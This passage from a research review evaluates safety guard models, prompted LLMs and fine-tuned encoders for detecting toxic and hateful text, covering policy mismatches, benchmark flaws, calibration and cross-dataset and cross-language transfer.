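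In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team at Alibaba introduced a third verdict, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. The training data contained few clear cases of such texts, so the team created the label from disagreements between models. They split the data in half and trained a strict and a lenient model on each half by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and texts on which the two models disagreed became "controversial". The label therefore marks texts near the boundary of Qwen's policy, which aren't necessarily the ones people would argue about.

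The policies treat ordinary rudeness differently:

| | Attack on a social group | Plain insult such as "You idiot" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Violence and hate | No category |
| ShieldGemma | Hate speech | Harassment |
| Qwen3Guard | Unethical acts | Unethical acts |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Depends on the user's policy | Depends on the user's policy |

### Fixed and supplied policies

A fixed-policy detector, such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint, learns its policy only from labelled examples, as a fine-tuned encoder does, so changing the policy means retraining the detector (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

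OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has versions with 20 and 120 billion weights, takes any policy the user supplies and reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. A gaming forum, for example, could use it to find posts about cheating. Llama Guard also accepts other policies, but its developers trained it on only one. Qwen3Guard's instructions include the same written policy that its developers used in training.

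Applying several policies at once is still difficult. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test that counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right for a text. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the general LLM it came from, and 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. The measure is strict, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would score only 47%.

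OpenAI also notes that classifiers trained on "tens of thousands of high-quality labeled samples" can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The company gives no figures, but it has little reason to exaggerate a weakness of its own product, and the claim is consistent with the results for prompted LLMs in earlier sections. It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard where harms change quickly, labelled samples are scarce, or an explanation matters more than speed. OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant texts, which a reasoning model then reviews. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of the total computation.

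### How much a policy mismatch matters

Inan and colleagues compared the first Llama Guard with two moderation services in 2023. They used AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of unsafe texts, so only scores in the same column are comparable:

| | Llama Guard's own test prompts | OpenAI's moderation dataset | ToxicChat |
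|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard and OpenAI's service each scored highest on data labelled under its own policy. Llama Guard led by 18 points on its own prompts and trailed by one point on OpenAI's dataset. ToxicChat, a set of messages that people sent to a chatbot, is the fairest test of the three because none of the developers had trained their detectors on it. Llama Guard led there by four points.

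Perspective API did worst throughout. It has no attribute for drugs or weapons, and it scored 0.054 on prompts about illegal weapons. On violence and hate, which are much closer to its purpose, it scored 0.578, compared with 0.857 for Llama Guard.

Llama Guard scored higher on OpenAI's dataset when given OpenAI's policy. It scored 0.837 with its own policy and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories. Adding two to four examples per category raised the score to 0.872, above that of OpenAI's own service. The examples helped more than the new categories, perhaps because they showed where OpenAI draws the line within each category.

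Further training also helps. Llama Guard fine-tuned on a fifth of ToxicChat's training data did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model fine-tuned on all of it, because its earlier training carried over to a dataset with different rules.

Strictness can matter even more than the list of categories. Users of Qwen3Guard can count "controversial" as either unsafe or safe. The F1 scores of the version with eight billion weights, in percent, were:

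| "Controversial" counts as | ToxicChat | OpenAI's moderation dataset | Aegis | WildGuard's test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 68.9 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Safe | 82.8 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 85.6 |

The model's answers are the same in both rows, but the stricter reading lowers the score by 14 points on ToxicChat and raises it by 15 on Aegis, a dataset made for another guard. Changing how the middle verdict counts would not help this much if the model were simply bad at recognising unsafe prompts.

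*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives Qwen3Guard an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks, ahead of 87.0 for the strongest competitor, PolyGuard, but this average uses the better of two settings for each benchmark. With one setting throughout, the average is 86.2 or 86.3, slightly behind PolyGuard. A user with no labelled texts can't tell in advance which setting will work better for them.

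### Fourteen open guards on one benchmark

The largest recent comparison, *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), tested 14 freely available models on 79,331 English texts from four sources. Three of the sources test whether a guard recognises harmful requests to a chatbot, in one case together with the chatbot's answers, and none of the three consists of arguments between people. BeaverTails supplies 11,553 texts, StrongREJECT 154 and HarmBench 103, all of them unsafe.

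The fourth source, RealToxicityPrompts, supplies 85% of the texts, including all the safe ones. It contains snippets of web text whose labels come from Perspective API scores instead of human judgements, so most of the benchmark measures how closely a guard agrees with Perspective API.

These are the results for seven of the models, with a program that flags everything for comparison:

| | Weights | Recall | Precision | F1 |
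|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8 billion | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| EthicalEye, an encoder | 0.27 billion | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Flagging everything | – | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

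Only six of the 14 models had a higher F1 than a program that flags every text would have. Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider missed harm worse than a false alarm, but such a program would rank first by recall. Qwen3Guard had the highest recall of the 14 models, 83.97%, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 46% of the safe texts.

Its first place also depends on counting the "controversial" label as unsafe. If that label counts as safe, recall falls to 46.75%, precision rises from 69% to 89%, and the model drops to tenth.

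Larger models were not reliably better. The correlation between size and recall was 0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with 14 models. Harsh and colleagues call the relationship inverse at one point, but the coefficient is positive. The guards also differ in policy and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Versions of the same guard are better for comparing sizes, and they show that more weights help a little, though apparently less than a suitable policy. On ShieldGemma's own test prompts, the best F1 rose only from 0.825 with two billion weights to 0.830 with 27 billion. For Qwen3Guard, the average over English prompts rose from 88.1 with 0.6 billion weights to 90.0 with eight billion.

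### Weak guards and mismatched policies

The results by category help to separate weakness from mismatch. The table gives the share of unsafe texts that four of the models caught:

| | Violence | Hate speech | Harassment | Profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 98% | 89% | 78% | 76% |
| ShieldGemma | 70% | 65% | 17% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 81% | 33% | 19% | 12% |
| EthicalEye | 19% | 48% | 90% | 92% |

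Llama Guard 4's results for profanity are at least partly due to its purpose. Its developers built it to catch dangerous requests and replies, and swearing is not dangerous in that sense. EthicalEye's developers built it to detect toxic language, and it misses most of the violent content, presumably because a request for help with violence can be politely worded.

A mismatch doesn't explain all the misses. Meta's policy for Llama Guard has covered hate speech since the first version, yet Llama Guard 4 caught only a third of the hate speech. ShieldGemma's policy covers harassment, which it defines as malicious, intimidating, bullying or abusive content aimed at another person, but the model missed five out of six such texts. Either these guards are poor at detecting content that their own policies cover, or many of the labels are wrong.

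Borderline labels explain only a small part of the misses. Harsh and colleagues counted a web text as unsafe if its Perspective score was above 0.5, but also published results for a cut-off of 0.7. Their figures imply that Llama Guard 4 caught 22% of unsafe web texts at the lower cut-off and about 29% at the higher one. It still missed most of the texts that Perspective API rated as clearly toxic.

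MetaHateBERT, an encoder trained to detect hate speech, had the lowest recall, at 16%. Harsh and colleagues attribute this to its narrow purpose. That would explain misses in the other seven categories, but not why it caught only 20% of the texts in the hate speech category.

The poor result for gpt-oss-safeguard is harder to interpret because Harsh and colleagues supplied the policies, one for each category. A vague or narrow policy would lower the score of even a good model. On ToxicChat, where OpenAI used a short handwritten policy, the same 20-billion-weight version had an F1 of 0.80. Rerunning the 14-guard test with differently worded policies would show how much of the model's low recall comes from the wording.

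### General LLMs and guards on the same texts

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general LLMs and four guards on the same texts. He took about 200 texts from each of seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and left one benchmark about everyday morality out of the comparison with guards. All six LLMs were open models from 2023 or 2024 with 7 to 32 billion weights. In this table, false alarms are the share of harmless texts flagged and misses the share of harmful texts not flagged:

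| | False alarms | Misses | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six general LLMs | 33% | 18% | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 9% | 0.14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11% | 50% | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 9% | 0.35 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% | 0.09 |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% | 0.08 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% | 0.16 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% | 0.18 |

All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the LLMs did on average. Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged almost everything, increases the LLM average considerably. Without it, the average falls to 23%, which is still higher than any guard's rate. Although OLMo 2 is a general LLM, its results were much like ShieldGemma's, with few false alarms and many misses.

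Some newer general-purpose models also have low false-alarm rates. Across all seven benchmarks, GPT-4.1-mini flagged 6% of the harmless texts and GPT-5.4-mini flagged 10%, though they missed 25% and 19% of the harmful ones. Guards therefore have the clearest advantage over the small open models of 2023 and 2024. WildGuard had the lowest overall error rate, 12% compared with about 14% for Qwen2.5-32B, but its training data overlapped with one of the six benchmarks.

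Hu links the guards' misses to gaps in their documented coverage. ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful texts in BeaverTails. The main reason is probably that these texts include many kinds of harm that ShieldGemma's policy doesn't mention, but its low recall for harassment in the 14-guard test suggests that this isn't the only reason.

Only two of the six benchmarks, ToxiGen and ToxiChat, are mainly about toxic language. ToxiChat is a set of conversations with offensive remarks and is unrelated to ToxicChat. The averages may therefore be weak evidence of how a guard would perform in a comment section. Hu released every model's answer to every text, so other researchers can calculate the guards' error rates on ToxiGen and ToxiChat alone.

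The LLMs' poorer calibration is easy to correct. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of a model's odds by a constant, *T*, chosen to fit a set of labelled texts. For Gemma 2 9B the best *T* was 6.2, which turns a probability of 99% into 68%. Scaling cut the model's calibration error from 0.17 to 0.04, lower than that of any uncorrected guard. The verdicts stay the same, because a probability above 50% remains above 50%. A platform with some labelled texts therefore has little reason to prefer a guard for its calibration.

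The choice between few false alarms and few misses depends on how common harmful texts are and how costly each kind of error is. Hu uses this formula for the cost per text:

cost = (1 − *π*) × false-alarm rate + *π* × *λ* × miss rate

Here *π* is the share of harmful texts and *λ* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose *λ* is 10. If 1% of texts are harmful, the expected loss is 0.08 for Llama Guard 3, 0.14 for WildGuard and 0.10 for flagging nothing. If 10% are harmful, the losses are 0.39, 0.23 and 1.00 respectively. WildGuard is therefore the better choice where harmful texts are common, but it is worse than no detector where they are rare.

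Hu also found that trivial changes to the prompt can reverse the balance between a general LLM's false alarms and misses, so a published error rate for a prompted LLM applies only to the prompt used to measure it. The LLMs answered A to flag a text and B to pass it. When he swapped the letters, OLMo 2's false-alarm rate on WildGuard's test set rose from 5% to 31%, and its miss rate fell from 33% to 9%.

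### Perspective API on TRuST

The strangest result for any moderation service is Perspective API's on TRuST. Atil and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.50, a precision of 0.48, a recall of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.59, with a threshold of 0.20. These scores correspond to roughly the following decisions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxic** | 358 | 107 | 465 |
| **Non-toxic** | 388 | 129 | 517 |

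The service flagged 77% of the toxic texts and 75% of the non-toxic ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. Atil and colleagues call the accuracy random and say it surprised them, but they don't investigate the cause.

Mismatched definitions must have caused some of the errors. TRuST counts politely worded stereotypes and sexual remarks as toxic, but not harmless swearing, which Perspective API often flags. Atil and colleagues cite earlier researchers who criticised the service for relying on surface patterns such as swear words.

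But even a detector that relied on swear words should do better than chance on TRuST, where such words are common in the toxic texts. The machine-written texts, about 40% of the test set, don't explain the result either, though many contain subtle prejudice or harmless remarks about minorities. If Perspective API were right about 70% of the human-written texts, it would have to do far worse than guessing on the machine-written ones, getting only 20% right, to average 50%.

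The threshold is also suspicious, even though it was the best one on the validation texts. On the test set, it gave a lower F1 than the 0.64 from flagging everything (a threshold of 0) and a lower accuracy than the 0.53 from flagging nothing (a threshold of 1).

Perspective API also did much better on Llama Guard's test prompts, which suit it less because many are requests for help with crimes. Its AUPRC on them was 0.728, while a random ranking would score about 0.48. It would be odd if the service could recognise some of these requests but no slurs or insults.

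A fault in the test is therefore the most likely explanation. For example, if the software had attached the scores to the wrong texts, Perspective API would have flagged about the same share of toxic and non-toxic texts, as it did. This is speculation, but researchers can easily check it by scoring the 982 texts again and calculating the AUC. They will have to do so before the service closes at the end of 2026, unless Atil and colleagues kept the original scores and publish them. Until someone checks, the result is not good evidence that Perspective API fails to detect toxic language. Audits with constructed sentences are a better source on its weaknesses.

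### Guards and task-trained models on human-written text

A platform choosing between a guard and a model trained on its own comments needs to test both on comments that people wrote to each other. Most guard benchmarks use prompts and chatbot replies, which Inan and colleagues note differ from human posts in style, length and the range of possible harms. A guard's input format can also be a poor fit for human posts. To test the model on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which contains web text, ShieldGemma's developers had to present each text as a chatbot's reply to an empty message.

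The web texts in the 14-guard benchmark allow the closest comparison. EthicalEye, the small encoder trained to detect toxic language, had the third-highest F1 on them:

| | F1 on web text |
|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8 billion weights | 0.70 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 0.69 |
| EthicalEye, 0.27 billion | 0.67 |
| Granite Guardian, 8 billion | 0.65 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 0.65 |
| Flagging everything | 0.64 |
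| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 0.33 |

EthicalEye, an encoder with a fifteenth of Qwen3Guard's weights, scored within two points of that model, so a guard's size and broad safety training helped little here. The comparison is limited because the labels come from Perspective API and EthicalEye's developers didn't train it on this dataset. A model fine-tuned on texts with the same kind of label would probably have scored higher.

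In *Guardians of digital safety*, AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's moderation model, Llama Guard 3 and general LLMs such as GPT, Gemini and Claude on posts from X, Amazon reviews and news articles. They concluded that LLM-based detectors produce few false positives or false negatives. This supports using such systems on human-written text, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on the same data would do better.

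Fine-tuning a guard on the task removes much of the policy problem, but it doesn't necessarily give the guard an advantage over an ordinary fine-tuned LLM. On the Chinese benchmark STATE ToxiCN, two fine-tuned guards scored about the same as an ordinary fine-tuned LLM. But on ToxicChat, Llama Guard needed far less training data than Llama 2. One possible reason is that ToxicChat consists of messages to a chatbot, the kind of text Llama Guard's developers had trained it on.

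A direct test could use human-labelled comments with published annotation guidelines. Researchers would run a guard first with its default policy and then with the guidelines as its policy, and then fine-tune it on the training comments, choosing its threshold on validation comments each time. They would also fine-tune an encoder on the same training comments. If the guard matched the encoder once it had the guidelines, the default policy was the problem. If it matched the encoder only after fine-tuning, the annotators were probably following habits that the guidelines don't mention. If it still scored lower after fine-tuning, it would be the weaker model for that task.

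## Training on one dataset and testing on another

Fine-tuned models usually beat prompted LLMs on new texts from the dataset they were trained on, but few users need to classify such texts. A forum that downloads an encoder fine-tuned on HateXplain will run it on its own comments, which come from different people, cover different topics and fall under different rules. Researchers simulate this with cross-dataset tests, training a model on one dataset and testing it on another without further training. In these tests, the scores of fine-tuned encoders tend to drop sharply, while those of fine-tuned LLMs drop less. Prompted LLMs aren't fine-tuned on any dataset, but their scores still vary widely between test sets.

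### What changes between datasets

In February 2026, Girón and colleagues published a large test of this kind with five hate speech datasets. They used three for both training and testing. Measuring Hate Speech has about 40,000 social media comments that vary in target and severity, HateXplain has social media posts, and Stormfront has posts from a white supremacist forum. They used the other two only for testing. ETHOS is a small set of short comments, and HateCheck is a set of sentences built to test for particular weaknesses.

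When a model is trained on Stormfront and tested on HateXplain, the test posts come from a different platform, with its own slang, topics and target groups. The definition of hate speech can also differ, even when the label has the same name. According to the 2021 review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, "hate speech" in one dataset can be fairly close to "hate speech" in a second and very different from it in a third.

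Classifiers can also do much worse on texts written long before or after their training texts, according to studies cited in *HALTT* (2026). Most of that evidence concerns BERT-based or older models, as *Hatevolution* (2025) points out, so it may not apply to LLMs.

A lower score on a new dataset doesn't show which of these changes caused it, but researchers can hold some of them constant. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022), for example, examines transfer between target groups after resampling every dataset to 30% hate speech, because differences in that share affect the results.

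### Relative AUC

Girón and colleagues use AUC, which measures how well a model ranks toxic texts above non-toxic ones. To summarise how well a model transfers, they divide one AUC by another:

relative AUC = AUC on the new dataset / AUC on the training dataset's test texts × 100%

BERT trained on HateXplain had an AUC of 0.866 on HateXplain and 0.600 on HateCheck, so its relative AUC (the second divided by the first) was 69%. This ratio understates the loss, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. BERT's margin over guessing fell from 0.366 on HateXplain to 0.100 on HateCheck, which is only 27% of its original size.

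A poor model can have a high relative AUC. Random guessing gets 100%, because its AUC is about 0.5 on every dataset. The highest average in the experiment, 194%, belongs to DeBERTa, another encoder, after training on HateXplain. Its AUC was 0.149 on HateXplain and averaged 0.288 on the other datasets, both far below 0.5. An encoder that had learned nothing would also score about 0.5, so this one had probably learned to tell the classes apart but had its labels or scores reversed. Reversing the scores would give 0.851 and 0.712, close to the other encoders' scores.

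### Fine-tuned encoders and fine-tuned LLMs

In this table, the first figure is the AUC on the training dataset's own test texts, and the second is the average AUC on the other four datasets:

| | Trained on Measuring Hate Speech | Trained on HateXplain | Trained on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.87 → 0.74 | 0.87 → 0.69 | 0.85 → 0.67 |
| RoBERTa | 0.87 → 0.74 | 0.87 → 0.71 | 0.89 → 0.75 |
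| ModernBERT | 0.88 → 0.75 | 0.86 → 0.68 | 0.86 → 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 → 0.85 | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.93 → 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.91 → 0.89 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.91 → 0.89 | 0.92 → 0.86 | 0.95 → 0.86 |

After training on Measuring Hate Speech, the four encoders averaged 0.74 to 0.78 on the other datasets and the eight LLMs averaged 0.85 to 0.91. The gap was much smaller on Measuring Hate Speech itself, where Gemma 3 27B led BERT by four points, compared with 15 points on the other datasets. An encoder that nearly matches a fine-tuned LLM in a same-dataset test, as in the Spanish and Chinese experiments, could therefore do considerably worse on another platform.

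The HateCheck figures are inconsistent. BERT's AUCs of 0.663 on HateCheck and 0.869 on Measuring Hate Speech give a relative AUC of 76%, but the paper lists 94%, and the other models' relative AUCs show similar discrepancies. One set of figures must be wrong. Without HateCheck, the LLMs still average higher than the encoders, at 0.84 to 0.89 compared with 0.76 to 0.79.

The experiment doesn't show why the LLMs transfer better. They are larger than the encoders and were trained on far more text, which may have included some of the test datasets. ModernBERT is fairly new and did little better than BERT, so the encoders' age is probably not the main reason. A model doesn't have to be very large to transfer better, since results improved more from the encoders to Llama 3.2 1B than from Llama 3.2 1B to Gemma 3 27B. Encoders may also rely more on particular keywords, a possibility that later experiments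 have tested directly.

*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) also found that larger models did better on unfamiliar datasets. It compares full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only a final classification layer. With NV-Embed, an LLM-based model that turns text into vectors, probing scored less than two points below full fine-tuning on the training dataset but up to seven points below it on others. A developer who looked only at the same-dataset score might well choose probing to save compute and miss the larger drop on other datasets.

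How well a model transfers to a new dataset also depends on its training set. On ETHOS, which none of the models trained on, all eight of Girón and colleagues' LLMs did best after training on Measuring Hate Speech. That dataset is the largest and the most varied of the three, so its size or its variety could be the reason. The 2021 review found no consistent answer on which properties of a dataset make models transfer well.

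Testing a model only on the dataset it was trained on can miss a failed training run. After training on HateXplain, Mistral 24B had a normal AUC of 0.924 on that dataset, but only 0.524 on HateCheck and an average of 0.658 on the four other datasets. It averaged 0.910 after training on Measuring Hate Speech. Repeated runs would show whether the low scores were due to chance or to a problem with training that model on HateXplain. DeBERTa's training run on Stormfront also failed, but its AUC was low even on Stormfront, at 0.615, and was 0.500 elsewhere.

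### Prompting and the ten-question checklist

Whether a prompted LLM beats an encoder trained on another dataset depends on the test set. This table compares BERT, fine-tuned on Measuring Hate Speech, with three ways of using Gemma 3 27B:

| | HateXplain | Stormfront | ETHOS | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.707 | 0.797 | 0.800 | 0.663 |
| Gemma, zero-shot | 0.605 | 0.806 | 0.832 | 0.868 |
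| Gemma, checklist | 0.806 | 0.873 | 0.895 | 0.906 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 0.844 | 0.914 | 0.891 | 0.906 |

Zero-shot Gemma beat BERT by 20 points on HateCheck but lost to it by 10 on HateXplain, so which model looks better depends on the dataset. Part of the reason may be that HateCheck's texts are clearer. Its developers constructed each sentence to test a specific point, whereas HateXplain's annotators disagreed about almost half of the posts.

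The checklist replaces the single question "Is this hate speech?" with ten narrower ones. The LLM decides whether the text

- targets a protected group or a member of one
- is hostile towards that target
- contains a slur
- dehumanises the target
- blames it for social problems
- calls for discrimination or exclusion
- threatens or wishes harm
- encourages violence
- expresses the writer's own view, as opposed to a quotation or satire
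- would make a reasonable member of the group feel attacked.

Each question goes to the LLM in a separate request so that one answer can't influence another. Each request includes a short explanation and a few worked examples. The decision tree then learns which of the 1,024 possible answer patterns a dataset's annotators labeled as hate speech.

A moderator who disagrees with the tree's decision can see which answer led to it. In one case, the text was a song lyric with several slurs. The LLM answered that it contained slurs but that the writer was quoting them, and the tree narrowly decided against hate speech, although the human label was hate speech. The most influential questions were about dehumanisation, threats, slurs, endorsement and encouragement of violence. Whether the text had a protected target mattered little, probably because a yes to the dehumanisation question usually implies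 one.

The checklist had a higher AUC than the direct question in 37 of 40 combinations of LLM and test set. For Gemma 3 27B on HateXplain, the direct question had an AUC of 0.605, while the checklist averaged 0.802 when its decision tree was trained on each of the two other training sets. But the direct question included no examples, and the decision tree had learned from thousands of labelled texts, so splitting up the question may account for only part of the gain.

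Fine-tuned LLMs still did better than the checklist overall. All eight LLMs averaged higher on the other datasets when fine-tuned on Measuring Hate Speech than when used with the checklist. Five did better than with the checklist when fine-tuned on Stormfront, and three did when fine-tuned on HateXplain. The checklist therefore seems most useful when the available training set is poor.

When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on Measuring Hate Speech, the checklist version had a better relative AUC than the fine-tuned version but was less accurate on every dataset. Its AUC was 0.642 on Measuring Hate Speech and 0.684 elsewhere, compared with 0.894 and 0.851 for the fine-tuned version. This is a problem for Girón and colleagues' argument that the checklist is more robust, which relies largely on relative AUC.

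Gemma 3 27B took 2.7 seconds per text to produce the ten answers on one graphics card. Producing them for all of Measuring Hate Speech took about 30 hours, and fine-tuning the same LLM took 35. The paper treats these times as comparable, but a platform would train the model once and would have to run the checklist on every new comment.

All eight LLMs were open models from 2024 or 2025 with at most 27 billion weights. Girón and colleagues tested none of the largest commercial models, so their zero-shot results are weak evidence of how well a leading LLM of 2026 would do.

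### Near-perfect scores in an earlier study

In an earlier study, *LLMs and Finetuning*, Nasir, Sharma and colleagues (2023) seemed to have solved the transfer problem. They trained small classifiers on the vectors that two LLMs, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, produced for texts from nine datasets. The best cross-dataset F1 scores ranged from 0.952 to 1. For example, a classifier trained on Reddit comments scored 0.992 on posts from Gab, another social network.

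Such scores are implausible for a task on which human annotators often disagree. Nasir and colleagues report in their limitations section that reviewers found some results too good to be true and worried that the training and test texts might overlap. The researchers also could not reproduce their own results three months later, because the models and software had changed.

The design is clearly flawed because the fine-tuned versions of the LLMs were trained on 1,000 texts from each of the nine datasets, so none of the test datasets was new to them. This can't fully explain the results, because the versions without fine-tuning also had near-perfect scores in the same-dataset tests. The template used for each text may also have contributed. It had fields for an instruction, an input and an output, and the output was the correct label. If the software filled in that field before it computed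 the vectors, the classifier could have based its prediction on the label itself. This is speculation, but the results are in any case not good evidence that LLMs transfer well.

### How much of the drop comes from the toxic share

Cross-dataset scores can fall sharply even when a model recognises toxic texts as well as before. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, a dataset of offensive English tweets, and tested it on MLMA, which has English, French and Arabic texts. Macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID, but on MLMA it was 0.431 for English, 0.366 for French and 0.254 for Arabic.

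They attribute the drop of 0.364 in English to the change of dataset, mainly to different annotation standards. They attribute the further drops of 0.065 in French and 0.177 in Arabic to language. On these figures, changing the dataset causes a much larger drop than changing the language.

But 88% of the English MLMA texts count as offensive, compared with about a third of OLID's, and macro-F1 depends on that share. A program that flagged everything would score 0.47 on English MLMA, more than the model did. The published results imply that on OLID the model caught 68% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. If both rates had stayed the same on English MLMA, the model's macro-F1 would still have fallen to about 0.61. Roughly half of the drop in English therefore comes from MLMA's larger share of offensive texts.

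The same correction changes the comparison between switching dataset and switching language. Offensive texts make up 80% of French MLMA and 73% of Arabic MLMA, so if error rates stayed the same, the model would score about 0.68 in French and 0.72 in Arabic. It fell short of the expected score by 0.18 in English, 0.32 in French and 0.47 in Arabic. Subtracting the English shortfall leaves 0.14 in French and 0.29 in Arabic for the change of language, which in Arabic lowers the score more than the change of dataset does. The calculation is rough, but it shows why a cross-dataset test should use AUC or equalise the share of toxic texts across datasets.

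### Transfer between languages

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on hate speech datasets in 14 languages and tested each version on all 14. On average, a model trained and tested in the same language had a macro-F1 of 85, compared with 65 for zero-shot GPT-4o. Training on English was much less useful for other languages:

| Test language | Llama 3 8B, trained on that language | Llama 3 8B, trained on English | Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | GPT-4o, zero-shot |
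|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 94 | 78 | 76 | 77 |
| Spanish | 90 | 74 | 79 | 75 |
| German | 90 | 69 | 74 | 75 |

For these three languages, fine-tuning on English was on the whole no better than using no training data. Some other language pairs did far better. A model trained on Urdu scored 85 on Hindi, the same as the model trained on Hindi. The worst pairs scored around 40; for example, a model trained on Chinese scored 38 on Arabic.

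Transfer was better between similar languages (a rank correlation of 0.46) and between datasets from overlapping periods (0.35). But each language had only one dataset, so the effect of language is hard to separate from that of the labelling rules. The English and French datasets share a label scheme and a definition of hate speech, which may help explain why transfer between them works fairly well.

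Bokaei and colleagues also examined individual mistakes. Models often recognised explicit hate even in a language distant from the one they were trained on. The model trained on Persian recognised a French post that combined a racial slur with a death wish. The model trained on Spanish caught open insults to feminists in Chinese, but it missed a remark that used an emperor's downfall to disparage women, because recognising that attack requires knowing the story.

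### Training on several datasets

If a model learns the labelling habits of one group of annotators, adding datasets from other groups might help it generalise. Researchers test this by training on all available datasets except one and testing on the one left out. *Generalizing Hate Speech Detection Using Multi-Task Learning* (2022) applied this test to a method that treats each dataset as a separate task, so the model doesn't have to merge different definitions into one. The method generalised best on seven of nine datasets.

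Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, repeated the idea with an LLM. They turned 36 English datasets, with about 650,000 examples, into questions and answers and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on them. The tests covered 17 tasks from nine of the datasets, from detecting hate speech to rewriting toxic text politely. The second column averages only the five tasks that ask whether a text is offensive, hateful or sexist:

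| | All 17 tasks | Five yes-or-no tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, zero-shot | 50.4 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained without the test dataset | 56.4 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, zero-shot | 55.3 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on the test dataset alone | 68.0 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on all 36 datasets | 70.3 | 78.2 |

Training Qwen3-4B on datasets other than the test dataset raised its average by six points on both measures. On the yes-or-no tasks, the trained model did no better than a prompted GPT-5-mini, which needed no training and received no definitions or annotation guidelines. Adding the test dataset's own training texts raised Qwen3-4B's average by another 14 points over all tasks and five on the yes-or-no tasks. When a model was already trained on those texts, adding the other 35 datasets improved results by only one or two points.

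Training texts from the same dataset as the test helped most where annotators had followed unusual rules. Three of the datasets include a task of judging whether an attack has a specific target. In two of them, over 80% of the training examples are labelled as targeted, and in the third, HatEval19, about half are. On HatEval19's version of the task, Qwen3-4B scored 33 zero-shot, 29 after training on the other datasets and 80 with HatEval19's own training texts. Training on other datasets was more useful for finding toxic spans. It raised the score on ToxicSpans from 22 to 42, and the score reached 64 when ToxicSpans' own training texts were included.

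Training on a dataset's own texts doesn't always improve scores on its test set. HatEval19 also has a plain hate speech task, on which Qwen3-4B scored 58 zero-shot and 57 after training on all the training data, including HatEval19's. GPT-5-mini scored 67. The test texts probably differ from the training texts in some important way, so even testing on the same dataset can resemble testing on a different one.

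Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on seven datasets in English, German and Vietnamese for *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection*. Its macro-F1 rose from 67 to 77 on those seven and almost as much, from 68 to 75, on nine others, including three in Spanish. Llama 3.2 1B improved by ten points on the first seven but only five on the others, which suggests that larger LLMs benefit more from this kind of training.

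Fine-tuning lowered some scores, which the average does not show. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 85 to 75 on AHSD, a set of English tweets. BERT scored 49 on AHSD after training on the seven datasets and 91 after training on all sixteen. Labelled texts from the same source as the test set can matter more than the number of datasets, especially for an encoder.

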